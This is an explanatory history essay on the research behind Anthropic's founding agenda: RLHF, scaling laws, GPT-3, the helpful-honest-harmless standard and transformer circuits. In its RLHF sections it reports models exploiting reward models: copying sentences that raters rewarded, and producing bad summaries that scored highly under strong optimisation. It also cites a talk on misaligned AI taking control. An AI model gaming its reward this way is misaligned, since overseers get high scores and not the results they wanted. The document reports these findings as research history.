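
Here x is the prompt, y is the text the model wrote, and r is the reward model's score. The probability of that text is π under the model in training and ρ under the original model, and β sets the size of the penalty. If training has made a text ten times as likely, the logarithm of π/ρ is about 2.3, and with β at 0.1 the text loses 0.23 points. The model benefits from drifting away from ordinary English only where the extra reward exceeds the penalty. In a test without the penalty, the model produced strings of repeated words.

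This penalty is the part of the method most clearly linked to Google Brain. Ziegler and colleagues took it from Natasha Jaques and others, some of them at Google Brain, who had used it in 2017 to tune a network that generated music. None of Anthropic's founders took part in the 2017 research.

The results were mixed. Training the model to continue a story in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style took only 5,000 comparisons, and people preferred its text to the original model's at least 86% of the time. Summarizing took 60,000 comparisons, and the trained model mostly copied whole sentences. People preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% of the time for news articles, but a program that copied the first three sentences of each text did slightly better.

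Ziegler and colleagues called their models "smart copiers" and gave two explanations for the copying. One was that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. When they checked 30 news summaries from each model, 29 from the copying model were accurate, against 19 from a model trained on human-written summaries. The other was that the people judging the summaries seemed to take a shortcut and reward copying, because it is much quicker to check whether a sentence appears in the original than whether a paraphrase is true. The model had learned what these people rewarded, which wasn't quite what the researchers wanted.

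In one run, a programming error reversed both the reward and the penalty, so training kept the model's English fluent while pushing it toward the text that people would rate lowest. The instructions had told people to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished.

### Better summaries in 2020

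A year later, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues tried to fix the problem with the judges. In 2019 new comparisons had arrived continuously during training, which made poor work hard to catch in time. The 2020 team sent comparisons to the judges in large batches and retrained its models between batches. It also gave the judges detailed instructions, answered their questions in a chat room and checked their work regularly. When choosing between two summaries, the judges agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another, whereas guessing would give 50%.

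The team collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts and trained models in the style of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. People preferred the smaller model's summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. The 6.7-billion-parameter model did better than both, and people preferred its summaries about 65% of the time even after the researchers corrected for their greater length. It also wrote good summaries of news articles, although it had trained only on Reddit posts.

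This is strong evidence that feedback can improve a model more than making it larger, at least on this task. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because the judging took thousands of hours and the researchers couldn't spend as much on high-quality human summaries for the other model to imitate. Training the larger model with reinforcement learning also took about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to one specialised chip running for 320 days.

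The version of RLHF that Anthropic later used for its preference models is much closer to these two papers than to the 2017 work on robots and Atari games. Most of the credit for building the working method therefore goes to OpenAI, and much of that credit goes to people who did not found Anthropic. A footnote in the 2020 paper describes it as a joint project of OpenAI's Reflection team, led by Christiano, and marks seven of the nine authors as having carried it out. Amodei is one of the other two. Brown and Mann appear in the acknowledgements for helping to train and evaluate the underlying language models.

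### Where the authors went

Fourteen people wrote the three papers, and only Amodei and Brown are among Anthropic's seven founders. Brown co-wrote the first two papers. Amodei co-wrote all three, which supports his description of himself as a co-inventor of the method.

Christiano, the only other author of all three, did not join Anthropic. He went on to run OpenAI's language model alignment team and had moved to the Alignment Research Center by December 2021 (Filan, 2021). Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu and Ryan Lowe stayed at OpenAI and helped apply the method to InstructGPT, a 2022 model trained to follow users' instructions. Legg stayed at DeepMind, which he had co-founded. Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI in 2021 and joined Anthropic only in 2024, so he had no part in its founding agenda.

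Anthropic therefore started with people who knew the method well, but OpenAI kept enough of its developers to continue without them.

### The method's limits

RLHF's inventors never presented it as a complete solution. Amodei told Wiblin in 2017 that it was "one little bit of progress" on one safety problem. He said it would have to work on a larger scale, and that people would not want AI systems to trick them.

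Stiennon and colleagues measured one of the limits by training a series of models to optimize an early reward model's score more and more strongly, then asking people to judge the summaries. The summaries improved at first but got worse with further optimization, even though the reward model predicted that they were getting better. Eventually its scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. A reward model learns from limited examples, so it mistakenly gives some bad summaries high scores, and a model trained hard enough on those scores will learn to produce them. The penalty for drifting from the original model delays this but doesn't correct the reward model's mistakes.

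In that experiment, people could see the problem by reading the summaries. Stiennon and colleagues expected it to become harder to spot as AI systems took on more important work and made subtler mistakes. They were especially interested in tasks where people can't easily judge the output, and suggested training AI systems to help judge it.

Christiano has since spoken about much larger dangers. In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (Christiano, 2023), he discussed how AI systems with the wrong aims might take control from people. He called the subject "a little bit on the crazier end", but said he believed what he was presenting, thought it mattered for how much people should worry about alignment, and was happy to debate it.

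The summarisation experiments can't show whether he is right, because a model that writes bad summaries with high scores is very different from one that takes control of anything. But they are a small, measured example of a more general worry, that training can reward a high score instead of the result people wanted. Stiennon and colleagues found the same fault when they replaced the reward model with a standard automatic score for summaries, so human feedback isn't the only cause.

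## Scaling laws and GPT-3

OpenAI needed a good enough language model before it could apply human feedback to language. Three items on Anthropic's list, AI and Compute (2018), scaling laws (2020) and GPT-3 (2020), come from the effort to improve language models by making them bigger. Anthropic's founders worked on all three at OpenAI. But researchers at Baidu had already found that systems improve predictably as they get bigger, and the type of network that OpenAI scaled up came from Google.

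### AI and Compute

OpenAI's *AI and compute*, published on May 16, 2018 by Dario Amodei and his colleague Danny Hernandez, estimated how quickly the computing power used in the largest AI training runs was growing. New algorithms and better data also drive progress, but computing power is much easier to measure.

Amodei and Hernandez measured training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or about 10²⁰ operations. If a paper described its network in enough detail, they counted the operations for one training example and multiplied by the number of examples. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time, usually assuming the chips ran at a third of their top speed. For AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that started the deep learning boom, the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. They aimed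 only to be right within a factor of two or three, which is accurate enough for a trend this steep.

OpenAI's full analysis, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, is named after the two ends of that trend. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that DeepMind announced in 2017, used more than 300,000 times as much computing power as AlexNet. Computing power had doubled every 3.4 months, or grown roughly tenfold each year. At the traditional pace for computer chips, doubling every two years, it would have grown sevenfold over the whole period. Better chips explain part of the difference, but most of it came from researchers paying to use more chips at once.

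The exact rate depends on which systems are counted. Amodei and Hernandez chose well-known results that used a lot of computing power for their time, and separately listed some important ones that used very little. Researchers later extended the count to 2022 and got a doubling time of 5.7 months.

It was also unclear how long anyone could afford such growth. The largest runs of 2018 used hardware that cost a few million dollars, so spending could still grow a lot, but not tenfold a year for many years. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018), a guest post for the forecasting project AI Impacts, addressed this question within two months.

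Amodei and Hernandez thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon. They concluded that even a reasonable chance of rapid progress made it "critical to start addressing both safety and malicious use of AI today".

### The scaling laws

*AI and Compute* measured how much computing power people were using, but not how much it improved performance. In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues measured that for language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*.

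A language model's loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. A loss of L means the model's uncertainty is about the same as if there were e^L equally likely next tokens.

The researchers trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, leaving out the ones that store the vocabulary. The training text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and that other users had rated well, in amounts from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. When neither data nor training time held a model back, its loss depended on its number of parameters, N, as follows:

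L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

This is a power law, which means that multiplying N by a given factor always lowers the loss by the same proportion. If N grows tenfold, the loss is multiplied by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, a drop of about 16%. By this formula, a model with 100 million parameters has a loss of 2.83, equivalent to choosing among 17 tokens, while one with a billion parameters has a loss of 2.38, or 11 tokens.

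The returns diminish quickly in absolute terms. Doubling a model's size lowers its loss by only 5%, and halving the loss requires a model about 9,000 times as large. The constant 8.8 × 10¹³ depends on how the researchers divided text into tokens, so it has no fundamental meaning.

Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for data and computing power:

| What grows | Formula for the loss | Fall in loss from a tenfold increase |
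| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters, N | (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | 16% |
| Tokens of training text, D | (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | 20% |
| Computing power in petaflop/s-days, C | (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | 11% |

Each formula applies only while the other inputs are plentiful. The formula for computing power also assumes that researchers split it optimally between a larger model and more text.

The network's shape hardly mattered. A model with six very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers, the shape OpenAI had used for its largest GPT-2 model. Researchers had put much effort into designing better networks, but for this type, at least, the number of parameters mattered far more than how they were arranged.

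The most influential result was about how to spend a fixed budget. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so

C ≈ 6 · N · D

and a larger model can read less text for the same money. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of text as C^0.27. With ten times the computing power, researchers should make the model about five times as large and give it only about twice as much text. They should also stop training early, when the loss is still about 10% above where it would eventually settle. Compared with the usual practice of training a smaller model almost to the end, this would reach the same loss with 65% less computing power.

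Kaplan and colleagues knew the laws couldn't hold forever, because language is partly unpredictable and no model can get its loss down to zero. Their formulas also contradict each other if extended far enough. At around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, the law for computing power predicts a lower loss than the law for data allows. They thought their estimate of this point could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. They also had no theory to explain the laws, which made it difficult to tell when to trust them.

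"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" did not establish what a lower loss would mean in practice. It noted that a smooth fall in the loss could hide sudden changes in what a model can do, just as steady economic growth doesn't show which inventions are behind it.

Kaplan and McCandlish led the research. Brown helped write the efficient version of the network they used, and Amodei advised throughout. Clark and Olah are among those thanked for discussions and comments on drafts, so six of Anthropic's seven founders had some connection with the paper. All six were at OpenAI, although Kaplan also listed Johns Hopkins University as an employer.

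### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI was making its language models larger before it had formulas for scaling. It released the first GPT model in 2018 and announced GPT-2, whose largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, in February 2019. Amodei told Midha that GPT-2 was what convinced him. When given five English sentences with French translations and then a sixth English sentence, it would try to translate the sixth, though nobody had trained it specifically to translate. The translations were terrible. According to Amodei and Midha, some people considered it a bad translation program, but Amodei and his colleagues thought the ability would improve as the models got larger.

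GPT-2 also worried them. In Anthropic's 2024 video, one founder remembers using it to write fake news articles and messaging Amodei that it might have huge policy implications. OpenAI initially withheld the full model because of possible misuse and released GPT-2 in stages over about nine months.

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested whether a much larger model, GPT-3, could do new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, with no further training. Alec Radford had first shown this ability, called few-shot learning, in OpenAI's language models. The team trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. The largest had about ten times as many parameters as any earlier language model that used all its parameters on every token.

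The arithmetic results show that an ability can jump even while the loss falls smoothly. The second-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, added two-digit numbers correctly only about half the time, while the largest was almost always right. Amodei was most surprised that GPT-3 could write simple Python programs. Nobody had collected code specifically to train it, and he estimated that Python made up between 0.1% and 1% of the text OpenAI had gathered from the web. He took this as a sign that a larger model trained on more code would do far better.

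The contribution statement in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* most clearly links the scaling laws to GPT-3. Kaplan and McCandlish "initially predicted that a giant language model should show continued gains", and they used scaling laws to help decide how large to make the model and its training data. Brown, Mann, Amodei and Nick Ryder ran the main training experiments, and Mann and Radford prepared the data. The statement also describes Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, as an early advocate of scaling up such models. Five of Anthropic's seven founders are among the 31 authors, and so is Mann.

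Amodei says on his website that he led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3. That describes his position fairly, but a large share of the ideas came from Radford and Sutskever, who both stayed at OpenAI when Anthropic's founders left. GPT-3 also needed the whole company's support. Kantrowitz (2025) reports in *The Making of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* that OpenAI gave the project 50% to 60% of its computing power, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars.

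### How later research corrected the laws

The 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* says the 2020 advice on compute budgets led to large models such as GPT-3. GPT-3 was very large for the amount of text it was trained on, with fewer than two tokens per parameter.

Kaplan and colleagues turned out to have recommended far too little training data. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind repeated the measurements and found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. They thought part of the difference came from the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment is during training. Researchers normally lower it gradually and reach the lowest value at the end. Kaplan and colleagues had mostly used one schedule for every run, however much training they wanted to study. A model measured partway through its schedule does worse than one whose schedule ends at that point, which distorted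 the comparison between short and long runs.

DeepMind tested the new rule by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. It did better than an earlier DeepMind model four times as large, trained with about the same computing power. By 2023 Amodei was stating the new rule as the basic logic of scaling laws: with n times the computing power, the model and its data should each grow by a factor of the square root of n. A tenfold increase in computing power therefore calls for a model about three times as large, instead of five times as large under the old rule.

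The correction changed how researchers divided their budgets, but the main finding survived. Loss still fell predictably as models and data grew.

Scaling laws describe what happens when researchers keep the method the same and make everything larger. A better method can produce a better model at every level of computing power. In his 2023 conversation with Midha, Amodei named data, computing power and better algorithms as the three elements of further progress. He expected large improvements even without new algorithms, and thought the biggest factor was that companies were spending more money.

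### Baidu

Amodei first saw the effects of scale at Baidu, before he worked at Google Brain or OpenAI. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he recalls arriving there in late 2014 as a newcomer to AI and finding that larger speech recognition networks and more data both helped. He says he "didn't measure things precisely in those days", but he and his colleagues did publish measurements.

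*Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015) trained a network with 68 million parameters on between 120 and 12,000 hours of English speech. As the data increased, the error rate, roughly the share of words the system got wrong, fell from 29.2% to 8.5%. The paper described this as a power law, with errors falling by about 40% for every tenfold increase in data. That fits the step from 1,200 to 12,000 hours, but the step from 120 to 1,200 hours cut errors by more than half, so the law was only approximate. Increasing the network's size from 18 million to 100 million parameters also lowered the error rate, from 10.6% to 7.8%.

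Amodei is listed first on that paper only because its 34 authors appear in alphabetical order. The paper shows that he worked in a group that measured the effects of scale in 2015, but not that the idea was his.

The group continued after he left. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) tested whether the pattern held beyond speech. Two of the researchers, Sharan Narang and Greg Diamos, had also worked on Deep Speech 2, and the new paper cited its results as earlier evidence. The team split large datasets for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech into subsets that roughly doubled in size, starting from as little as 0.1% of the whole, and looked for the best model they could train on each. The experiments would have taken a single chip about 50 years.

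In all four areas the error followed

ε(m) = α · m^β

where m is the number of training examples, α depends on the task, and β is negative. Theory had mostly predicted that β would be −0.5 or −1. The measured values were between −0.07 and −0.35, so ten times as much data cut the error by between 15% and 55%, depending on the task. Better network designs lowered the curve but didn't make it steeper.

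Baidu's research contained most of the idea behind OpenAI's paper and came out two years earlier. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that it was perhaps the closest to their own work. They added precise laws for model size and computing power, and a rule for allocating a computing budget. Hestness and colleagues at Baidu had found that data needs to grow faster than model size, but Kaplan and colleagues found the reverse. In 2022, DeepMind found that the two should grow at about the same rate.

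*A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) appeared four months before OpenAI's paper and predicted a model's error from its size and the amount of training data together. It too credited Baidu's study.

Amodei told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he set out his own broader theory in a 2017 document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which wasn't specifically about language models. He also recalls that GPT-1 had just come out when he wrote it. OpenAI published GPT-1 in June 2018, so either he had seen the results early or the date is a little off. He was at OpenAI in either case.

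### The physicists

Kaplan and McCandlish's background in physics shows in their paper. They compared their formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature without describing its individual molecules. They hoped somebody would find a theory that explains their formulas, as statistical mechanics explains the gas law by the behaviour of molecules.

Amodei, who studied physics before moving to biophysics, suggested on the Lex Fridman Podcast why loss falls smoothly as networks grow, though he called the idea pure speculation. Many natural processes produce a few large fluctuations and a long, smooth series of smaller ones. Language may be similar, with a few very common patterns, such as basic grammar, and many rarer ones. A small network would learn only the common patterns, and each increase in size would add some of the rarer ones. If the frequencies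 of these patterns fall smoothly, the loss should too.

The founders also think physics gave them confidence. In their video, one says AI researchers seemed afraid of ambitious ideas after the field's earlier disappointments, and another jokes that physicists are arrogant enough not to mind. Physics may be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, since Baidu's researchers had measured much the same kind of law in 2017.

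### What came from Google

Google's main contribution was the transformer, the type of network behind all the GPT models (the T stands for "transformer"). Eight researchers, many of them at Google Brain, introduced it in June 2017 in the paper "Attention Is All You Need". Earlier language networks usually read a text one word at a time and carried a summary forward. During training, a transformer processes all the words in a passage at once and calculates how much each word should draw on each earlier word to predict the next one. Chips that do many calculations at the same time can therefore train it much faster.

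Kaplan and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, a common kind of network that reads word by word, to measure how much a model's design mattered. The two predicted tokens near the start of a passage about equally well, but LSTMs did worse on later tokens because they made less use of the preceding text. Without transformers, scaling up would probably have produced weaker language models for the same money.

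None of Anthropic's founders helped write the transformer paper. Amodei had left Google about a year before it came out, and Olah was still at Google Brain but was working on interpretability. OpenAI learned about the transformer by reading about it, as any other laboratory could. According to Kantrowitz, Google made little use of the discovery.

Google also supplied much of the evidence for the growth in computing power. Several of the most compute-intensive systems in AI and Compute came from Google, including a translation system at 79 petaflop/s-days and an automated search for network designs at 22. AlphaGo Zero, which used the most computing power, came from Google's subsidiary DeepMind. AI and Compute also cited the transformer, at 0.089 petaflop/s-days, as an example of important research that needed very little computing power.

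These were Google's contributions to the whole field. Anything the founders personally brought from Google to this line of research is much harder to find. Brown may have become a better engineer at Google Brain, but nobody credits his time there with the methods behind GPT-3. Amodei's experience with scale came from Baidu, and Kaplan and McCandlish had never worked at Google. The three scaling items on Anthropic's list have the weakest personal connection to Google Brain, even though GPT-3 could hardly have existed without Google's research.

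### Whether scaling was safety research

In the 2024 video, Anthropic's founders describe scaling as part of their safety work. A founder says they did the scaling work within the safety team that Amodei had started at OpenAI, because predicting trends in AI would help persuade people to take safety seriously. A founder also says that reinforcement learning from human feedback on language models was "the whole reason for scaling these models up", because the existing models weren't smart enough for it.

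"AI and Compute" supports the claim about forecasting. In 2018, it measured a trend, made a cautious prediction, and used that prediction to argue for safety work, long before Anthropic gave any account of its own history.

The scaling laws paper offers much less support. Its introduction and discussion never mention safety, and it names the authors' employers but not their teams. It presents the laws as a way to predict performance and use computing power efficiently. Christiano commented on it, so people working on safety knew about the research, but that doesn't establish why OpenAI did it.

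Some evidence from the time supports the claim about human feedback. OpenAI applied RLHF to GPT-2 in 2019, the year the model came out. In *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao reports that Amodei told her in 2019 that he wanted a language model strong enough for people to discuss human values with it and give it feedback. People also moved between the two kinds of work. Daniel Ziegler, an engineer on the safety team in 2018, led the 2019 feedback experiments and then helped build GPT-3.

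But "the whole reason" is too strong, especially for GPT-3. Human feedback worked well on the 6.7-billion-parameter model in OpenAI's summarisation research, and GPT-3 was 26 times as large. Human feedback may explain why the safety team wanted better language models, but not why OpenAI used more than half its computing power on one that large.

Hao's account suggests other motives. She reports that Amodei had come to see larger language models as perhaps the fastest path to human-level AI, and that he wanted to use all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once. Some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually. Amodei argued that OpenAI should build the largest model as fast as possible but delay its release, so the company would have time to make the model safe before competitors caught up. Sutskever wanted to test his own ideas about scale, and other leaders wanted to raise the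 company's profile.

OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020, which made that plan harder to follow. Hao writes that GPT-3 led DeepMind to put more resources into language models and prompted interest at Meta and in China, although most companies made their largest investments only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. She doubts the argument that somebody else would soon have done the same, because no other company had been willing to spend so much on such an uncertain product.

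Harsher critics within the AI safety community argue that Amodei and his colleagues were doing capabilities research, which makes AI more powerful, and calling it safety. If they wanted more time to make AI safe, the critics say, they shouldn't have published formulas that competitors could use to build better models. The critics also say human feedback made matters worse by turning language models that were hard to control into products that companies could sell.

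The complaint about publication is weaker than the one about GPT-3. Baidu had published similar scaling laws in 2017, and the 2019 paper on predicting error came out before OpenAI's, so other researchers would probably have worked out the rest before long. Far fewer organisations could have paid to train GPT-3, and a working model was more persuasive than a graph of scaling trends.

Christiano has defended faster scaling on different grounds, arguing that if developers hold back while chips keep getting cheaper, somebody could later scale up suddenly and leave society little time to adjust. He thinks, in hindsight, that using the available hardware earlier reduced this danger. The critics reply that buying more chips also leads manufacturers to make more of them, so the gap between the hardware available and the hardware in use doesn't close.

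The founders' main reply is that safety research needs powerful models. When Midha asked about the apparent paradox of a company scaling up AI while warning about its speed, Amodei answered that the best solutions to safety problems almost always involve AI itself. For instance, a stronger model is better at judging whether another model's answer is harmful, and may help people interpret a weaker one. He thought researchers who had worked on safety separately from the development of AI hadn't been very successful.

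This is a good reason for safety researchers to have access to powerful models, but a weaker one for building the most powerful model in the world, since many of the methods Amodei had in mind could be tried first on smaller models. The founders may well have been thinking about safety all along, as "AI and Compute" suggests, but their critics are right that the work made AI more capable and encouraged others to follow.

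The scaling laws also influenced when the founders left. One person who left with Amodei told Hao that the cost of training a leading model would keep rising, so if they wanted to start their own company, they had to do it soon.

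## Anthropic's first papers, 2021 to 2022

Anthropic published its first research papers in December 2021, eleven months after its founding. In March 2022, Daniela Amodei told the Future of Life Institute that building capable models was central to the company's work, with a "helix of safety research" wrapped around every project. Dario Amodei compared large models to infrastructure, such as a computing cluster or an office. He thought a newly trained model was probably unaligned, and that safety depended on what researchers did with it next.

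Anthropic's early papers, unlike its 2021 funding announcement, describe its methods in enough detail to trace their origins. Six of them cover most of the founding agenda. Three are about training an assistant, two are about interpretability, and one is about what people can and can't predict about large models.

### The helpful, honest and harmless standard

Askell and colleagues wanted to align a general-purpose text assistant with human values. They thought most earlier alignment research dealt with specialised systems, tested one technique on a small part of the problem, or was rather speculative. That had been reasonable when no capable general-purpose model existed to study, but language models could now attempt almost any task in text, so the team wanted to work on the problem directly.

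They called an AI system aligned if it was helpful, honest and harmless:

- A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task, asks for any details it needs, and suggests a better approach if the request is ill-informed.
- An honest assistant gives accurate information and is right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence. It doesn't imply that it can do things it can't, such as book a flight.
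- A harmless assistant isn't offensive or discriminatory, and it politely refuses to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb.

These aims can conflict, since an assistant can't help one person build a bomb without harming others. The definition also leaves open whose values the assistant should follow and how to combine the values of people who disagree. Askell and colleagues acknowledged both problems. They chose the three words partly because the words were easy to remember.

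The contribution statement credits the idea to Amanda Askell, who had helped write the GPT-3 paper at OpenAI. The team also considered a fourth word, "handleable", for an assistant that always responds to feedback and carries out instructions as people intended. They compared it to corrigibility, an idea that Soares and three co-authors had set out in 2015, so this part of their thinking came from neither Google Brain nor OpenAI. OpenAI's researchers adopted the language of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness in their 2022 paper on InstructGPT, citing Anthropic.

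### What a prompt could do

The team trained seven language models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each on 400 billion tokens. Training the largest took about 1.2 × 10²³ operations, roughly two-fifths of what GPT-3 needed. About 10% of the training text was Python code, at least ten times the share Amodei had estimated for GPT-3.

The simplest way to make such a model act as an assistant is to put suitable text before the conversation. A language model tends to continue text in the same style, so if the text shows a polite and accurate assistant, the model will usually write like one. Kaplan and Olsson wrote a 4,600-word prompt for this purpose, containing 14 invented conversations.

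To test the prompt, the team wrote about 200 questions, each with a better and a worse answer, and checked which answer each model ranked higher. The prompt improved the results, and larger models did better with it, even on harmlessness, which none of the invented conversations demonstrated. Larger models wrote more toxic text than smaller ones when they weren't given the prompt. The prompt reduced toxicity, and when the opening text was toxic, the reduction was greater in larger models.

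Researchers worried that aligning models would make them less capable, an effect called an "alignment tax." The prompt did make small models worse at programming, apparently because it confused them, but the two largest models wrote slightly better code with it.

This is encouraging but limited evidence. The researchers wrote the test questions themselves and didn't try to separate good values from general ability, so larger models would have done somewhat better anyway. In about 6,000 comparisons by contractors, ratings rose steadily with size up to 13 billion parameters, then barely rose after that. The contractors preferred the 52-billion-parameter model to the 13-billion-parameter one only 55% of the time. The researchers didn't believe the two were equally capable and blamed the judging, because the contractors had only simple instructions and a reason to finish quickly.

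A long prompt also uses up computing power and part of the text that a model can read at once. The team therefore trained a model to make the same predictions without the prompt as the original made with it, a technique they called context distillation. It minimises

L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

where C is the prompt, X is ordinary text, p₀ is the original model, p_θ is the model in training, and D_KL measures how far apart their predictions are.

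Training a model on the prompt would have a different effect from giving it the prompt. A model given the numbers from 1 to 63 predicts 64 next. If it is trained on that list instead, it learns that such lists are common, but it doesn't start its next text at 64. Context distillation worked nearly as well as the prompt, although contractors chose the prompted model about 53% of the time.

### Imitation and preference modelling

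Askell and colleagues didn't expect prompts to be enough, because a prompted model may only imitate the kinds of text it has already read. They compared two ways of training on examples. In imitation learning, the model learns to reproduce good answers. In preference modelling, it reads pairs of answers and learns to give the better one a higher score, r. Its error on each pair is

L = log(1 + exp(r_bad − r_good))

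This is the formula from the 2017 human preferences paper in another form, with a single score for the whole text instead of the sum of the scores for each step of a video clip.

Preference modelling did much better than imitation when answers ranged from poor to excellent, as with summaries, and its advantage often grew with model size. The two did about equally well when answers were simply right or wrong, as with code that either passes its tests or doesn't. One likely reason for the difference is that imitation must train either on only the best answers, which are scarce, or on mediocre ones too, while preference modelling can use both good and mediocre answers.

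Human comparisons are expensive, so the team looked for free ones. They took 1.1 million pairs of Reddit comments and 5.8 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, using readers' votes to decide which answer was better. Another 1.4 million pairs came from Wikipedia, where editors had repaired suspected vandalism. Models with more than about a billion parameters needed fewer human comparisons if they were first trained on these pairs.

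Surprisingly, labeling the public examples just "good" or "bad" worked better than teaching the model a full ranking. With 500 human comparisons, this improved accuracy by about 5 percentage points. The researchers suspected that a model has to unlearn a detailed ranking when the next task ranks things differently. They tested this by teaching models an arbitrary ranking of 676 letter pairs, then a different one. The first ranking helped less the more it differed from the second, and when the two were very different, it was worse than no early training.

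Most of the technical setup came from OpenAI. The models' proportions followed the scaling laws paper, the training closely followed GPT-3's, and one of the datasets came from OpenAI's 2020 research on summaries.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* contributed much less. Askell and colleagues cite it once, in their discussion of related work, as one of two "suggestions for global research plans". They don't take a method, definition or experiment from it, or organise their paper around its five problems. It may still have had a general influence, since Amodei and Olah worked on both papers and researchers don't always cite what shaped their outlook. But the single citation is poor evidence that Anthropic set out to work through the 2016 list.

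### Circuits in language models

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) tried to reverse-engineer language models, as Olah's team at OpenAI had done with an image classifier. They began with transformers of at most two layers, whereas GPT-3 has 96. They also removed the neurons (the MLP layers) and kept only the attention heads, which move information from one position in a text to another.

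An attention head does two separate things. It decides which earlier positions to read from, and it copies something from them. It then adds the result to a running list of numbers at the current position, which the researchers called the residual stream. Because each head only adds to this list, they could write a one-layer model as a sum of separate paths:

T = Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σₕ Aʰ ⊗ (W_U W_OVʰ W_E)

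T turns the tokens so far into a score for every possible next token. W_E converts a token into a list of numbers, and W_U converts such a list into scores. The first path can use only the current token, because Id moves nothing between positions. It can represent, for instance, that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Each of the other paths belongs to one head, h. Aʰ sets how much the head copies to each position from each earlier one, and W_OVʰ determines what it copies.

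An attention head in a one-layer model can learn only rules such as "if A appeared earlier and the current token is B, then C is more likely". In a two-layer model, a head can also use the output of an earlier head, and the researchers found that this produced what they named an induction head in the small models they studied.

Suppose each word is one token, and the text so far is "Ada Quill arrived late. Ada". The name did not appear in the model's training data.

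1. A head in the first layer copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "Quill" now holds a record that "Ada" came just before.
2. At the second "Ada", the induction head in the second layer searches for earlier positions with a record of "Ada". It finds "Quill".
3. It copies "Quill", which raises that token's score as the next word.

Once the model has written "Quill", the same steps make "arrived" more likely, so the model can repeat a whole passage. A single layer can't do this because its heads compare the current token directly with each earlier token and so have no information about the token before "Quill".

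The rule works for any pair of tokens. To test this, the researchers gave the model a random sequence of tokens repeated three times. This input looked nothing like the model's training text, but the induction heads still found the right positions.

The researchers kept the image work's aim of reading an algorithm from a network's weights, its idea of superposition, and its style of publication, with interactive diagrams and comments from outside researchers. They had to find a new way to analyse attention heads, which the image classifier didn't have. Elhage and colleagues noted that other researchers had already derived much of the mathematics, and thought their own contribution was using it to work out what a model was doing.

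Olah's earlier image research had relied on finding individual neurons that a person could understand. This didn't carry over to language models, where the Anthropic team found few such neurons beyond the early layers. The team left neurons out of its analysis and called this a major weakness, since they account for about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

A programming error affected one diagram, which showed how the heads in a two-layer model depended on each other. The corrected diagram showed more connections than the original. Two of the induction heads also used a head that reads the last several tokens, but the basic explanation still held.

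Olah led the work on "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits", laid the foundations of the framework and discovered induction heads. He developed the framework with Nelson Elhage, Catherine Olsson and Neel Nanda over the year before publication, so most of the work was done at Anthropic. Of the six people who wrote OpenAI's first circuits article, only Olah is also an author of this paper. Two of the others, Gabriel Goh and Nick Cammarata, appear in the acknowledgements.

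### Induction heads and in-context learning

GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, and nobody knew how. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) suggested in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads might be the mechanism behind most of this ability. They used "in-context learning" broadly to mean any improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text, and measured it as the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th. The idea of comparing losses at different positions came from OpenAI's scaling laws paper.

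Reading the weights is much harder in larger models, so Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads there by their behaviour. They gave a model a sequence of random tokens and then repeated it. A head counted as an induction head if, during the repeat, it attended to the token that had followed the current token the first time and raised that token's score.

They studied 34 transformers during training and found several kinds of evidence:

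- **Timing.** In models with more than one layer, in-context learning improved abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The difference in loss grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, equivalent to choosing among a third fewer tokens. Induction heads formed in the same period.
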